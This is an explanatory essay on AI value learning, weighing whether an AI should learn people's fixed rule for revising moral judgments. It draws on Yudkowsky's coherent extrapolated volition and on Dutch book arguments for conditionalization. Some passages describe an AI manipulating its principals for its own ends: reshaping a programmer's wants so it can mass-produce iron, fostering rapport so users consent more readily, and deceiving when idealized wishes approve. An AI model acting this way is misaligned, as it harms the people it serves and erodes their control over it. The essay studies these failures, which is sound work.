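# Should an AI treat human values as a fixed rule for revising changing judgments?

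## Changing judgments and the rules that revise them

Value learning means building an AI that infers its aims from human behaviour or feedback instead of having a programmer specify them. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that most work on alignment treats human preferences as fixed targets, although decades of research in psychology and economics have found that preferences shift with age, hunger, company and the wording of a question. Moral judgments shift as well. A designer therefore has to decide whether the AI should learn the judgments people hold today, the ones they will hold later, or the rule by which they revise their judgments. The answer depends partly on an older dispute in philosophy about whether a rational person must follow one fixed rule when she changes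 her beliefs.

Suppose Ana eats fish and sees nothing wrong with it. An AI assistant plans her meals and orders her groceries. A year later, she thinks eating fish is wrong. She could have come to this view in at least four ways.

- She reads a study which shows that fish suffer.
- She reads nothing new, but thinks harder about what she already knows. She would never treat a dog the way a trawler treats a cod, and she cannot find a difference between them that matters.
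- She lives for a year among vegetarians. Nobody argues with her, but by the end the fish counter puts her off.
- Someone drugs her, or works on her with lies and pressure until she gives in.

The assistant can't decide which of these changes to follow by looking only at Ana's final judgment, because she ends up with the same one in all four stories. The stories differ in how she reached it.

Almost everyone will want the assistant to follow the study and ignore the drug, but neither of the two simplest designs does both. An assistant that keeps to Ana's original judgment will go on buying fish after the study has convinced her. If it instead follows her latest judgment, it obeys whoever drugged her, which could be the assistant itself. Ammann's essay sequence *The Value Change Problem* addresses both dangers by requiring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor block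 legitimate ones. Here, a legitimate change is a change of judgment that ought to count in deciding what the AI aims at.

The two middle stories are harder. Thinking looks like the most respectable way to change one's mind, but where it leads may depend on luck. In the discussion under the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant grants that a person who hears convincing moral argument A but not B may end up with different life goals from someone who hears B but not A. Perhaps Ana thought of the dog because she had walked past one that morning. During her year among vegetarians, she may have learned something about how people can live, or she may just have conformed, and quite possibly she couldn't tell which. Outside influence alone can't disqualify a change of mind. As Kanwal and Tran observe, moral education and public health campaigns set out to shape what people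 want, and whole institutions treat that as their job.

Ana may also just have been tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Some of them may have reconsidered. Others were presumably not paying attention, and an AI trained on their answers should not preserve the effects of their inattention.

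### Judgments and revision rules

A *judgment* is what a person thinks right, good or preferable at a given time. It differs from an urge, since Ana can crave a tuna sandwich while judging that she ought not to eat it. A *revision rule* is whatever determines a person's later judgments, given her present ones and some new input such as evidence, argument or experience. Ana has such a rule, at least in a loose sense, even if she could never state it.

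People can share a judgment and differ in the rule behind it. Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben both think that eating fish is fine, Ana because she assumes that fish feel no pain and Ben because he gives no weight to the pain of animals. If both read the study suggesting that fish do feel pain, Ana will change her mind and Ben won't. Two people with the same rule can also disagree about eating fish if only one of them has seen the study.

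For a simplified person one can write the rule down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, did so for a simulated population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They represent a person's values as a point in a space of several dimensions, and at each step the point moves by the sum of four pushes:

new values = old values + exploration + social influence + AI influence + learning

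Exploration shifts a person's values slightly at random. Social influence moves them towards the average of her neighbours' values, AI influence moves them towards the assistant's model of what she values, and learning moves them towards the values that work best in her surroundings. Ana's year among vegetarians would be mostly social influence.

An equation like this could in principle forecast what Ana will think next year, but it adds up the four pushes without separating those her assistant should respect from those it should discount. "Ana's revision rule" can mean everything that moves her judgments, including the drug, or only the process that works on evidence, argument and experience. In the narrower sense, the drug tampers with the process and is not an input to it. The definition above uses the narrower sense, so anyone who relies on it needs to explain where experience ends and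 tampering begins, since some influences, such as a year of gentle social pressure, are hard to classify.

### What value learning tries to learn

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's values as a set of pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the valuation she would give it if she encountered it. Together, the pairs form a value function V. The person reveals V through her behaviour, and the AI builds its own representation of it, V′. Because V concerns how she *would* judge outcomes, she can have values about things she has never thought about.

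Many different value functions fit the same behaviour. Ana buys salmon every Friday. She may think eating fish is fine, she may never have thought about it, or she may think it is wrong but give in to temptation. An assistant should act differently depending on which is true, but no number of receipts can settle that without an assumption about when Ana acts on her values and when she slips.

For some purposes, it would be enough for the assistant to copy Ana. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning an explicit utility function, which captures what people care about by giving each course of events a numerical score for how good it is. An AI could then pursue those things more capably than people can. An assistant that copies Ana does no better than she does, but one that knows what she is after could find the dinner she would have chosen with more time and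 knowledge. Mistakes about V are more serious under this larger aim, because the assistant will act on V in situations where Ana's own behaviour offers no guidance.

Tomašev and colleagues consider reinforcement learning from human feedback the most common method in practice. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. Keswani and colleagues note that developers who want a model to reflect moral preferences usually collect those preferences once. In Ana's case, this would record only the judgments she held on a particular day.

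Some researchers do allow for a person who is still finding out what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system has to work out her true preferences while her choices are still a poor guide to them. The paper's mathematical model assumes that her true reward function is fixed and that she gets better at acting on it over time. This seems right for thrillers but much less clearly right for Ana and the fish, because it would mean that Ana's later judgment was, in some sense, what she valued all along.

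### Credence, conditionalization and rigidity

Philosophers have an exact theory of revision rules, but for beliefs. Its basic quantity is *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Its central rule is *conditionalization*. If a person learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any claim A should equal her old credence in A given E:

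new P(A) = old P(A given E) = old P(A and E) / old P(E)

Let E be "fish feel pain" and A be "eating fish is wrong". Ana starts with a credence of 0.4 in E. Her credence in A is 0.7 if fish feel pain and 0.1 if they don't. Her overall credence in A is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is why she eats fish.

| | At the start | Conclusive study | Suggestive study | Year among vegetarians |
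|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, given that they do | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, given that they don't | 0.10 | no longer arises | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Eating fish is wrong | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Suppose that the study is conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the update as zeroing and rescaling. Ana sets the probability of every possibility in which fish feel no pain to zero. Two possibilities remain: fish feel pain and eating them is wrong (0.28), and fish feel pain and eating them is fine (0.12). She scales both up by the same factor until they add to 1, which gives 0.70 and 0.30. Their ratio is still seven to three, so the study has not changed her earlier judgment of how likely it is that eating fish is wrong if they feel pain.

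Real studies are rarely conclusive. If this one only raises her credence in fish pain to 0.8, she can use a more general rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. She keeps her two conditional credences unchanged and weights them by her new credences that fish do and don't feel pain, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

In both study columns, any remaining conditional credences are the ones Ana started with. This is *rigidity*, the condition that credences given E stay the same when the credence in E changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls it invariance and notes that updating by conditionalization on E is equivalent to preserving it. Jeffrey did not think that rigidity always holds. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) recounts that he also denied that there is any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about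 the world.

The last column shows a failure of rigidity. After her year among vegetarians, Ana knows no more about fish than before, and her credence that they feel pain is still 0.4. But she now thinks that eating them is very probably wrong if they feel pain, and might well be wrong even if they don't. Her credence that eating fish is wrong is now 0.62, close to where the suggestive study would have left it, but here it changed because her conditional credences did.

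This doesn't necessarily mean that Ana's revision rule changed. The table covers only two claims, and a year of shared meals gave her evidence about many others, such as how little she misses fish or what thoughtful people think about the question. She may have conditionalized on all of that evidence, in which case a bigger table would show that every relevant conditional credence stayed the same. Or it may be that no table she could have drawn up beforehand would account for the change. Much of the disagreement about fixed rules is about which of these descriptions fits people better.

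Thinking harder raises a different problem, because it gives Ana no new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case of the same kind. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. This rightly made him more confident in his theory, though he had made no new observation. Conditionalization, as usually understood, allows no change of credence without new evidence. The standard reply is that Einstein did learn the logical fact that general relativity implies the old data, and that he conditionalized on this fact. But Bayesian theory also seems to require certainty about logical facts from the outset, which is a problem for this reply. Anyone who wants to describe Ana's reflection about dogs and cod as following a fixed rule will need a similar reply.

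### From beliefs to values

Philosophers have argued that someone who plans to update by any rule other than conditionalization exposes herself to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Another idea from this literature is *Reflection*, the principle that a person should defer now to the opinions she will later hold. This sounds sensible when she expects to read a good study, but much less so when she expects to be drugged.

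Moral judgments resemble beliefs in some ways. They vary in strength, respond to evidence, and guide action. If a rational person is committed to a single rule for revising her beliefs, and her moral judgments are enough like beliefs, then a constant rule underlies Ana's changing views about fish, and value learning has a fixed target. The analogy could fail, however. Biologists might one day settle a bet on whether fish feel pain, but it's hard to say who could settle a bet on whether eating them is wrong. Some philosophers also deny that moral judgments are beliefs, and on their view the 0.34 in the table can only measure the strength of Ana's inclination.

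### Three views

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a person's moral thinking, however much it changes, develops from one particular starting point. The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a question that distinguishes the competing views well. If someone's preferences change, did she mean something different by "I should" before and after the change, or was she wrong at one of those times?

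On the *fixed-rule view*, Ana's values are one unchanging rule for revising her judgments, and what she thinks about fish on any given day is an output of that rule that may be wrong. On this view, an AI should learn the rule and use it to tell which of her judgments are mistakes.

The *open-rule view* holds that people also revise the rule, in ways nobody can write down beforehand. An AI that learned Ana's present rule perfectly would still have to leave her room to change it.

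On the *successive-values view*, a changed value is a new value, not a better estimate of the old one, so Ana need not have been wrong before or after the change. The AI then has to decide how to weigh her earlier values against her current ones.

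## The view that values are a fixed rule

The fixed-rule view grew out of a problem in AI design. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who gives a powerful AI one principle, "Do what I want", and who comes fairly close to building what he had in mind. The AI scores each possible outcome by what the programmer wants and how much of it exists:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
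|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | +20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | +60 |

The AI scores an outcome by multiplying the quantity of a thing by how strongly the programmer wants it, counting no desire as zero, a weak desire as one and a strong desire as two. This formula rewards the AI for changing what the programmer wants, even though it looks like a reasonable rendering of "Do what I want". Suppose X is hard to get and Y, perhaps iron atoms, is easy. While the programmer weakly wants X, the AI can earn 20 points only with difficulty. If it changes him so that he strongly wants iron, it can earn 60 points or far more by making iron, so it alters him and then fills the world with iron.

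An assistant that scores itself on how well Ana's dinners match her wishes has the same choice on a smaller scale. It can raise its score by learning to cook or by getting her to love plain rice.

Yudkowsky considers three repairs and rejects them all. The designer could make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, but the AI would still gain by making the programmer want something it can supply with near certainty. If the designer forbids the AI to change the programmer at all, it can't talk to him, since any conversation changes him a little. If the designer forbids only certain ways of changing people, the AI has a reason to look for others. A later commenter replied that an easy patch is to define the programmer's values by facts from before the AI began running, which it can no longer alter.

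This removes the incentive but leaves open which facts to use. An assistant that froze Ana's judgments on the day she installed it would ignore the fish study, so under the fixed-rule view it would instead freeze the rule she had that day for revising her judgments.

### The two calculators

Yudkowsky thinks the AI in the table goes wrong because its designer misunderstands what kind of question people are asking when they ask what is right. He compares two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. The adding calculator computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The self-predicting calculator computes the answer to "What will this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?"

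If a fault makes the adding calculator show 6, it has made a mistake. The self-predicting calculator can't make a mistake, because any number it shows, whether 6 or 900, is the correct answer to the question of what it will show.

An AI that aims at whatever people end up wanting treats them as calculators that predict their own output, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they are calculators that add. When Ana wonders whether she should stop eating fish, she is thinking about the fish, not trying to forecast her own decision. Yudkowsky rejected Ord's summary of his view, on which "I should do this" means "I would try to do this if I were fully informed", because it still makes Ana's question about herself.

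His main evidence is that people don't like the idea of someone altering them to want something easily obtained. One commenter doubted this, arguing that people take up ascetic philosophies to want less and that many would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change their tastes to serve something they care about more, such as their health, and don't change that deeper concern. This reply seems right about the juice, though the second commenter admitted that the general claim would be very hard to test.

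Nobody can write out the question that people are asking. Yudkowsky's attempt includes how to save his people, how everyone can have more fun and how they can get more control over their lives, then mentions about a thousand other things without listing them. He imagines an adding calculator that wants to build an AI but cannot read its own circuits. It can't tell the AI which question it computes, but it can point the AI at the circuits, so that the AI works out the question from them and then answers it. It must not tell the AI to produce whatever the calculator outputs, because that would turn the calculator back into the self-predicting kind.

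### How a fixed rule can change its own standards

Yudkowsky allows for very deep changes of mind, so a fixed question is less rigid than it sounds for someone like Ana. In his account, arguments can change what a person values for its own sake, and even what she counts as a moral argument. He holds only that all these changes develop from one starting point.

Suppose Ana used to dismiss any appeal to feeling as sentimental. Then a friend reminds her that she knew it was wrong to kick a dog long before she could say why. Ana cares about consistency, so she concedes that she can sometimes learn from feelings, and she begins to find arguments persuasive that she would once have dismissed. She has changed her standards for a reason she could accept by her old ones. After decades of such changes, she may hold views that her younger self would find absurd, but one could still trace each step back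 to where she began.

Ord asked for more precision, using the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would ever move her. Ord wanted to know which question Mary has been asking when she asks what she should do. Yudkowsky answered that her starting point includes both her present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. Following those arguments through gives her *extrapolated volition*, which in this case is a concern for the sum of pleasure. He takes Mary's word "should" to refer to this extrapolated volition, because people who ask what they should do ordinarily allow that an argument might change their minds.

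Some of his readers found the word "computation" unhelpful, so he also described morality as an abstracted idealized dynamic. It is a *dynamic* because it unfolds. A man sees someone whip a slave and thinks little of it, but at home he imagines himself in the slave's place and concludes that slavery is wrong. He has observed nothing new. The answer was latent in what he already had, as the number 1,957 is latent in a rectangle of pebbles with sides of 19 and 103. Morality is *idealized* because people judge actual results against what the process would produce without errors. If a hundred calculators each go wrong a tenth of the time, none of them sets the standard for 19 × 103, but an output of 1,959 is still a mistake. It is *abstracted* because the same process can run in different materials, so two people who think about a moral question separately can expect to reach the same answer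 more often than they would by chance.

On the fixed-rule view, when Ana reflected on dogs and cod, she may have worked out an answer that her rule already implied.

### The case for the view

On this view, people can be morally wrong even if there is no moral law outside human minds. If Ana's own rule, given the facts about fish pain, leads to the conclusion that eating fish is wrong, then she was wrong about fish from the beginning, even though she felt no doubt.

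A person can also make progress. Ord asked whether two good changes can add up to a bad one, as when a person approves of her second outlook while holding her first, and of her third while holding her second, but would not have approved of the third while holding the first. Yudkowsky called such a sequence progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization.

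Manipulation, by contrast, does not change the values an AI should serve. On Yudkowsky's account, a hostile AI that reprograms Ana's brain harms her, and something other than "should" then directs what she does. A commenter gave an extreme example in which powerful beings reprogram all humans to enjoy murder, even when they are the victims. An AI that serves people's current wants would start arranging murders, but one that had learned how people revised their judgments before the reprogramming would have no reason to.

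The fixed-rule view is attractive for value learning because it provides a target that doesn't move. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of finding out what people want from the problem that what they want changes over time. On the fixed-rule view, the second problem largely turns into the first, because the assistant can treat Ana's changing judgments as noisy evidence about a rule that stays the same. The paper itself denies that human values define a unique, static target, so on its account this would be wishful thinking.

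The view risks being empty, because everything Ana ever thinks grows out of some starting point, including what she thinks after the drug. Yudkowsky looks to the starting point itself for a way to tell growth from damage. Ana now changes her mind in response to facts and arguments and objects to being changed by drugs, so only the changes from facts and arguments count as growth. Yudkowsky says this is his own moral judgment, and he notes that some religious believers would insist on never changing their values. If the betting arguments for fixed rules of belief carried over to values, they might supply a more neutral test. Without one, an AI also has to learn from Ana which changes she considers legitimate and which she considers tampering.

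### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already outlined an AI that would act on the output of such a process. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Someone who knows where the diamond is would not really help Fred by handing him box A.

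To extrapolate a volition is to work out what a person would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky proposed four improvements:

- *Knowing more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *Thinking faster*, which also covers thinking better. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see a simpler way and prefer it.
- *Being more the people we wish we were.* Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred in him he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
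- *Having grown up farther together.* People form their views in company, so the AI should model them as they influence one another, and not as if each sat alone in a padded cell.

Under this design, Ana's assistant would try to work out what she would think about fish after she had read the study, compared the dog with the cod, and noticed how much of her new disgust came from wanting to fit in. Yudkowsky intended the AI to do this for all of humanity at once.

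Applying a fixed rule for revising judgments differs from forecasting what people will actually think. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical in which ancient Greeks have to program a superintelligence. If they wrote in their own values, the AI might pursue glorious deaths in battle. They could instead have it adopt whatever people believe a thousand years later, but the AI would influence those beliefs, and by then people might have ruined their own minds while trying to improve them. The Greeks would need to specify which kinds of change count as improvement, such as changes from learning facts or hearing more arguments.

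People's extrapolated wishes can also rewrite or replace the extrapolation procedure itself, so the programmers only need a first version good enough to find out which version people would want. Yudkowsky insists on a strict order for the extrapolation. A person can ask what she would call wise if she knew more and thought faster, and then put the question again to the person she would become. She can't start by asking what she would call wise if she were wiser, because she would already need to know what wisdom is.

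### Where people's extrapolations diverge

Yudkowsky names several ways an extrapolation can go wrong. It has *spread* when its result depends on chance, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. It has *muddle* when it contradicts itself, as when she would refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. Its *distance* is how hard the result would be to explain to her present self.

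The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, without much spread or muddle. It considers the strength and clarity of wishes as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the essay, he questions whether to put these rules into the first version, because requiring compromise might make bad rules hard to replace.

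The AI leaves a matter alone where people's wishes diverge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to stay alive but people would differ about pizza toppings, so the AI protects their lives and does not interfere with the toppings. If wishes diverged on almost everything, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop safely and not force an answer. He accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing in this sense, but he expected a good deal of agreement, since many disputes rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. His examples included Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, while those who hate mostly hate each other, but such examples are thin evidence for a claim about billions of people. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts the proposal among its forerunners, does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

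Agreement among idealized people could also be dangerous. *Position* (2026) calls the proposal "volitional all the way down", because it judges what is right only by what idealized people would want. If they approved of some well-meant deception, the AI would deceive. The paper would require a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish could override, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed.

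Yudkowsky had considered writing a list of rights into the first version but decided against it, because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He preferred to consider a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only let it go ahead or stop it. This protects people from a terrible result only if the judge recognises it as terrible. Yudkowsky also expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify anyone alive today, which would make the judge's decision difficult.

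### Which rule does a brain follow?

This view assumes that there is a fact about which rule Ana has. A calculator that shows 1,959 for 19 × 103 may be a faulty multiplier, or it may be a sound machine for another operation that usually agrees with multiplication but gives 1,959 here. It obeys the laws of physics either way, but people can settle the matter by asking what its makers intended. Ana had no makers. She was shaped by natural selection, which favoured whatever spread her ancestors' genes, and that is hardly a standard for what she ought to value.

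Suppose Ana reads the study and goes on eating fish. One could say that her rule requires her to stop and habit kept her from following it, or that her rule makes an exception for the food she grew up with and she followed it correctly. Both descriptions fit the same brain. They differ in which of its processes they count as part of the rule and which as interference, and a brain scan would not show that distinction. Yet on the fixed-rule view, the distinction determines whether Ana is making a mistake.

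The role of luck in reflection is a further problem. In the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky granted that hearing the same arguments in different orders might lead people to different stable positions. It would then be unclear which position answered Ana's question. And if she settled into a contradictory position that no argument could shift, the contradiction would seem to be part of her rule, so she could no longer be wrong about it, and the view would lose one of its main attractions.

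One reply is that physical facts never single out one correct description of what a machine computes, and that people manage without one, just as engineers build sound bridges without a perfect model of them. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because an engineer can check the model against the bridge. Ana's rule is supposed to be what she checks her judgments against, and she has nothing further to check the rule against.

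Yudkowsky's own reply is better. He would have the AI explore all the orders in which a person might hear the arguments and treat what the results have in common as her extrapolated volition. Another commenter asked which influences the AI should include, and whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument. Somebody has to rule that out, and Yudkowsky conceded that any choice of idealization is itself a moral guess, open to challenge. He pointed out that even a phrase like "all relevant arguments" assumes a distinction between influences one approves of and influences one doesn't.

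Still, a rough idealization may be enough for some questions. Perhaps every version of Ana that she would recognise as thoughtful objects to letting fish suffocate slowly on a deck, but these versions disagree about eating a fish that died without pain. An assistant could safely act on the shared objection to suffocation. There may be no fact about what her rule implies for eating the fish, in which case her later decision would not reveal something she had valued all along. So the reply supports the fixed-rule view only for judgments on which the idealized versions of a person agree.

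### Is a procedure easier to specify than a list of values?

One of the main practical attractions of learning a rule is that people might agree on the rule even if they could never agree on a list of values, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on how to measure it. Arbital describes the hope that such people might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes and accept the result.

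In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that it helps to encode a rational procedure and let it produce an AI's values. The argument is aimed at alignment schemes built on *constructivism*, the position of philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard that people construct moral truths through rational procedures rather than discover them. Constructivists disagree about the procedure and what it delivers, and no amount of data about how people behave can show which of them is right, since facts about what people do don't settle what they ought to do. Asking people how they would like to resolve conflicts between their values doesn't help either, because their answers express further values, which also conflict.

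Spizzirri adds that a procedure can give different results once AI has changed the world in which the procedure runs. For example, a rule might require an assistant to get its user's consent. When designers write the rule, consent means an explicit yes. Later, the assistant has built an emotional rapport with the user, because trusting users are easier to assist. She now says yes to things she would otherwise have refused, and the designers never had to decide whether that counts as consent.

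A flaw in one version of the extrapolation procedure shows how much can turn on a detail. People's conflicting wishes need some method of combination, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a kind of parliament in which delegates bargain. If the bargaining failed, one randomly chosen delegate would get to decide everything. In a note of 2023 in the Arbital article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing what is wrong with this. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks break down, each of the others can expect at best

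0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × (+1) = −0.01

which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1 percent every resource there is, in exchange for a promise not to build hell. A rule for breaking deadlocks has handed the future to the worst people in it. Yudkowsky added that anyone who can't reliably spot this isn't fit to implement the proposal, and that this might include himself. The article had in any case called the design far too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI.

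Defenders of the fixed-rule view can answer that nobody has to choose between philosophers' procedures, because the AI would learn the procedure from people's minds. But in his exchange with Ord, Yudkowsky said that the AI would do this within an extrapolation framework that its designers had defined, which means the designers would still do some of the specifying.

Defenders of this view have a better answer, which is that the procedure can replace itself. Spizzirri objects to *closure*, the point at which a specification stops updating from the people it governs. A system is closed if both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective are fixed. Yudkowsky's design allows both to change. However, the first version chooses its own successor, and he admitted that different first versions might lead to different end states, each the best by its own standard. He didn't much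 mind, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have been asking one fixed question, since two incompatible end states can't both be the correct answer.

Spizzirri instead proposes an AI whose values keep forming through its dealings with people and never become fixed. Spizzirri concedes that such values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and that critics could fairly call the idea a placeholder for a solution. The proposal also brings back the problem of the programmer and the iron. If an AI helps shape the values it then serves, its designers need a way to tell whether it has helped people think or only made them easier to please, and a fixed rule was meant to provide one.

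## The betting argument for a fixed update rule

The fixed-rule view lacks a neutral test, but it would have one if consistency alone required everyone to follow the same rule for changing their minds. There is a well-known argument that consistency does require this for beliefs. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis proved, in a handout for a Princeton seminar, that anyone who plans to update by a rule other than conditionalization is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. She makes some of the bets before her evidence comes in and the rest afterwards. Paul Teller published the proof with Lewis's permission in 1973, and Lewis published his own version in 1999.

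It is unclear who could settle a bet on ethics, so this example uses a factual question about fish. Let A now be "fish suffer" and E "the study finds that fish learn to avoid injury". The study is still under way. Ana's credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in A given E is 0.6. Conditionalization requires her to set her credence in A to 0.6 if she learns E. But she plans to set it to 0.8, perhaps because she feels she owes the fish the benefit of the doubt.

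### The three bets

Ana values a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true at her credence in that claim. At a credence of 0.6, she will buy or sell it for 60 cents. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out a version of Lewis's argument that, with Ana's numbers, involves these bets:

- *The sale.* Today, Ana sells the bookie a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if fish suffer. If the study doesn't find E, they cancel the sale and she returns his money.
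- *The side bet.* Also today, Ana and the bookie bet on the study. He pays her 10 cents if it finds E, and she pays him 10 cents if it doesn't.
- *The purchase.* If the study finds E, then after reading it Ana buys a ticket from the bookie for 80 cents that pays $1 if fish suffer.

Every bet is fair by Ana's credences at the time she makes it. The sale price matches her credence in A given E, the even odds on the side bet match her credence of 0.5 in E, and the purchase price matches the credence she will have after reading the study. Her gains and losses in dollars are as follows:

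| | Sale | Side bet | Purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finds E, fish suffer | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Study finds E, fish don't suffer | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Study doesn't find E | 0 | −0.10 | no bet | −0.10 |

If the study finds E, Ana pays 80 cents for the same ticket she sold for 60, so she loses 20 cents whether or not fish suffer. The side bet pays her 10 cents if the study finds E and costs her 10 cents if it doesn't, so she loses 10 cents in every case.

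In general, let d be her credence in E, n her credence in A given E, and r the credence in A that she plans to have after learning E. With tickets that pay $1, her loss in dollars is

d(r − n) = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10

If r is lower than n, the bookie takes the other side of every bet and she loses d(n − r). She avoids the loss only when r equals n, meaning that she plans to conditionalize.

No finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone who conditionalizes and whose credences obey the laws of probability, even if some of the bets are made after the evidence comes in. Bruno de Finetti proved that obeying those laws is enough when all the bets are made at one time. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) explains that, against someone who conditionalizes, a bookie who bets both before and after the evidence comes in can achieve nothing that he couldn't achieve by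 betting beforehand.

Ana may never meet such a bookie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who is open to a sure loss can simply refuse to bet, and a bookie who took the wrong side would guarantee her a gain. So losing money can't be what is wrong with her plan. Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, who first used arguments of this kind, regarded the underlying fault as a sort of inconsistency. Ana puts two prices on one ticket in the same circumstances. She thinks it would be worth 60 cents if the study found E, but she plans to pay 80 cents for it if the study finds E.

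### What the bookie has to know

Lewis's proof relies on three conditions. First, the possible pieces of evidence must form a *partition*, a list in which exactly one item will turn out to be true. Here the list is E and not-E. Second, Ana must never mistake her evidence, so she becomes certain of E only if the study really found it. Third, the bookie must know her plan before he makes the first bet.

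The bookie's advance knowledge matters most for the fixed-rule view. He has to decide today whether to buy the ticket from Ana or sell it to her, and the right choice depends on how her credence will change. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* explicitly states the assumption that the bookie knows at the outset whether Ana's planned credence is above or below her present credence in A given E. The bookie also needs some idea of the size of the gap to set the side bet.

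Suppose instead that Ana has no plan and will settle on a probability only after reading the study and thinking about it. The bookie guesses that it will be 0.8 and buys her ticket for 60 cents, but it turns out to be 0.4, so she will pay only 40 cents to get the ticket back. If he sells at that price, she makes 20 cents on the ticket and another 10 on the side bet. If he keeps the ticket, he is making an ordinary gamble on the fish.

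An AI assistant with a good model of Ana might have predicted her final credence better than she could, and won money from her fairly reliably. Her losses wouldn't show that she is irrational, just as losing a coin bet to someone who has already seen the result wouldn't. Rescorla applies the same standard to evidence. If the bookie learns the truth while the agent is misled, his profit is hardly a sign that she is irrational. The bets can reveal a fault in Ana only if she knows her plan as well as the bookie does. Skyrms stipulates that the agent's updating rule is public knowledge, and grants that the proof does not show that a person must have such a rule.

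Defenders of conditionalization have adjusted the rule accordingly. The usual formulation governs the credences a person actually ends up with. Pettigrew (2018), in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*, rejects this because the person might decide in the meantime that her earlier opinions were biased, or that they gave too little weight to how well a hypothesis would explain the facts. Changing her mind in this way isn't irrational, so it can't be irrational to end up with credences that differ from those conditionalization would have produced. Pettigrew therefore defends a rule for plans, on which the credence in A that Ana now plans to adopt if she learns E should equal her present credence in A given E.

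The betting argument can apply to someone who has not put her plan into words. Pettigrew describes someone who is disposed to respond in a particular way to a certain kind of evidence, E, but lacks the concepts to describe it. She has no credence in E, and so no credence in A given E for her disposition to match. She is still open to a Dutch book unless a credence in E could be added to those she has so that her disposition agrees with conditionalizing on E. This seems to help Yudkowsky, who thinks that people follow a rule nobody can write out, but someone who can't describe her disposition may well not know where it will take her, and then a bookie who exploits it again knows something she doesn't.

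### Refusing the first bet

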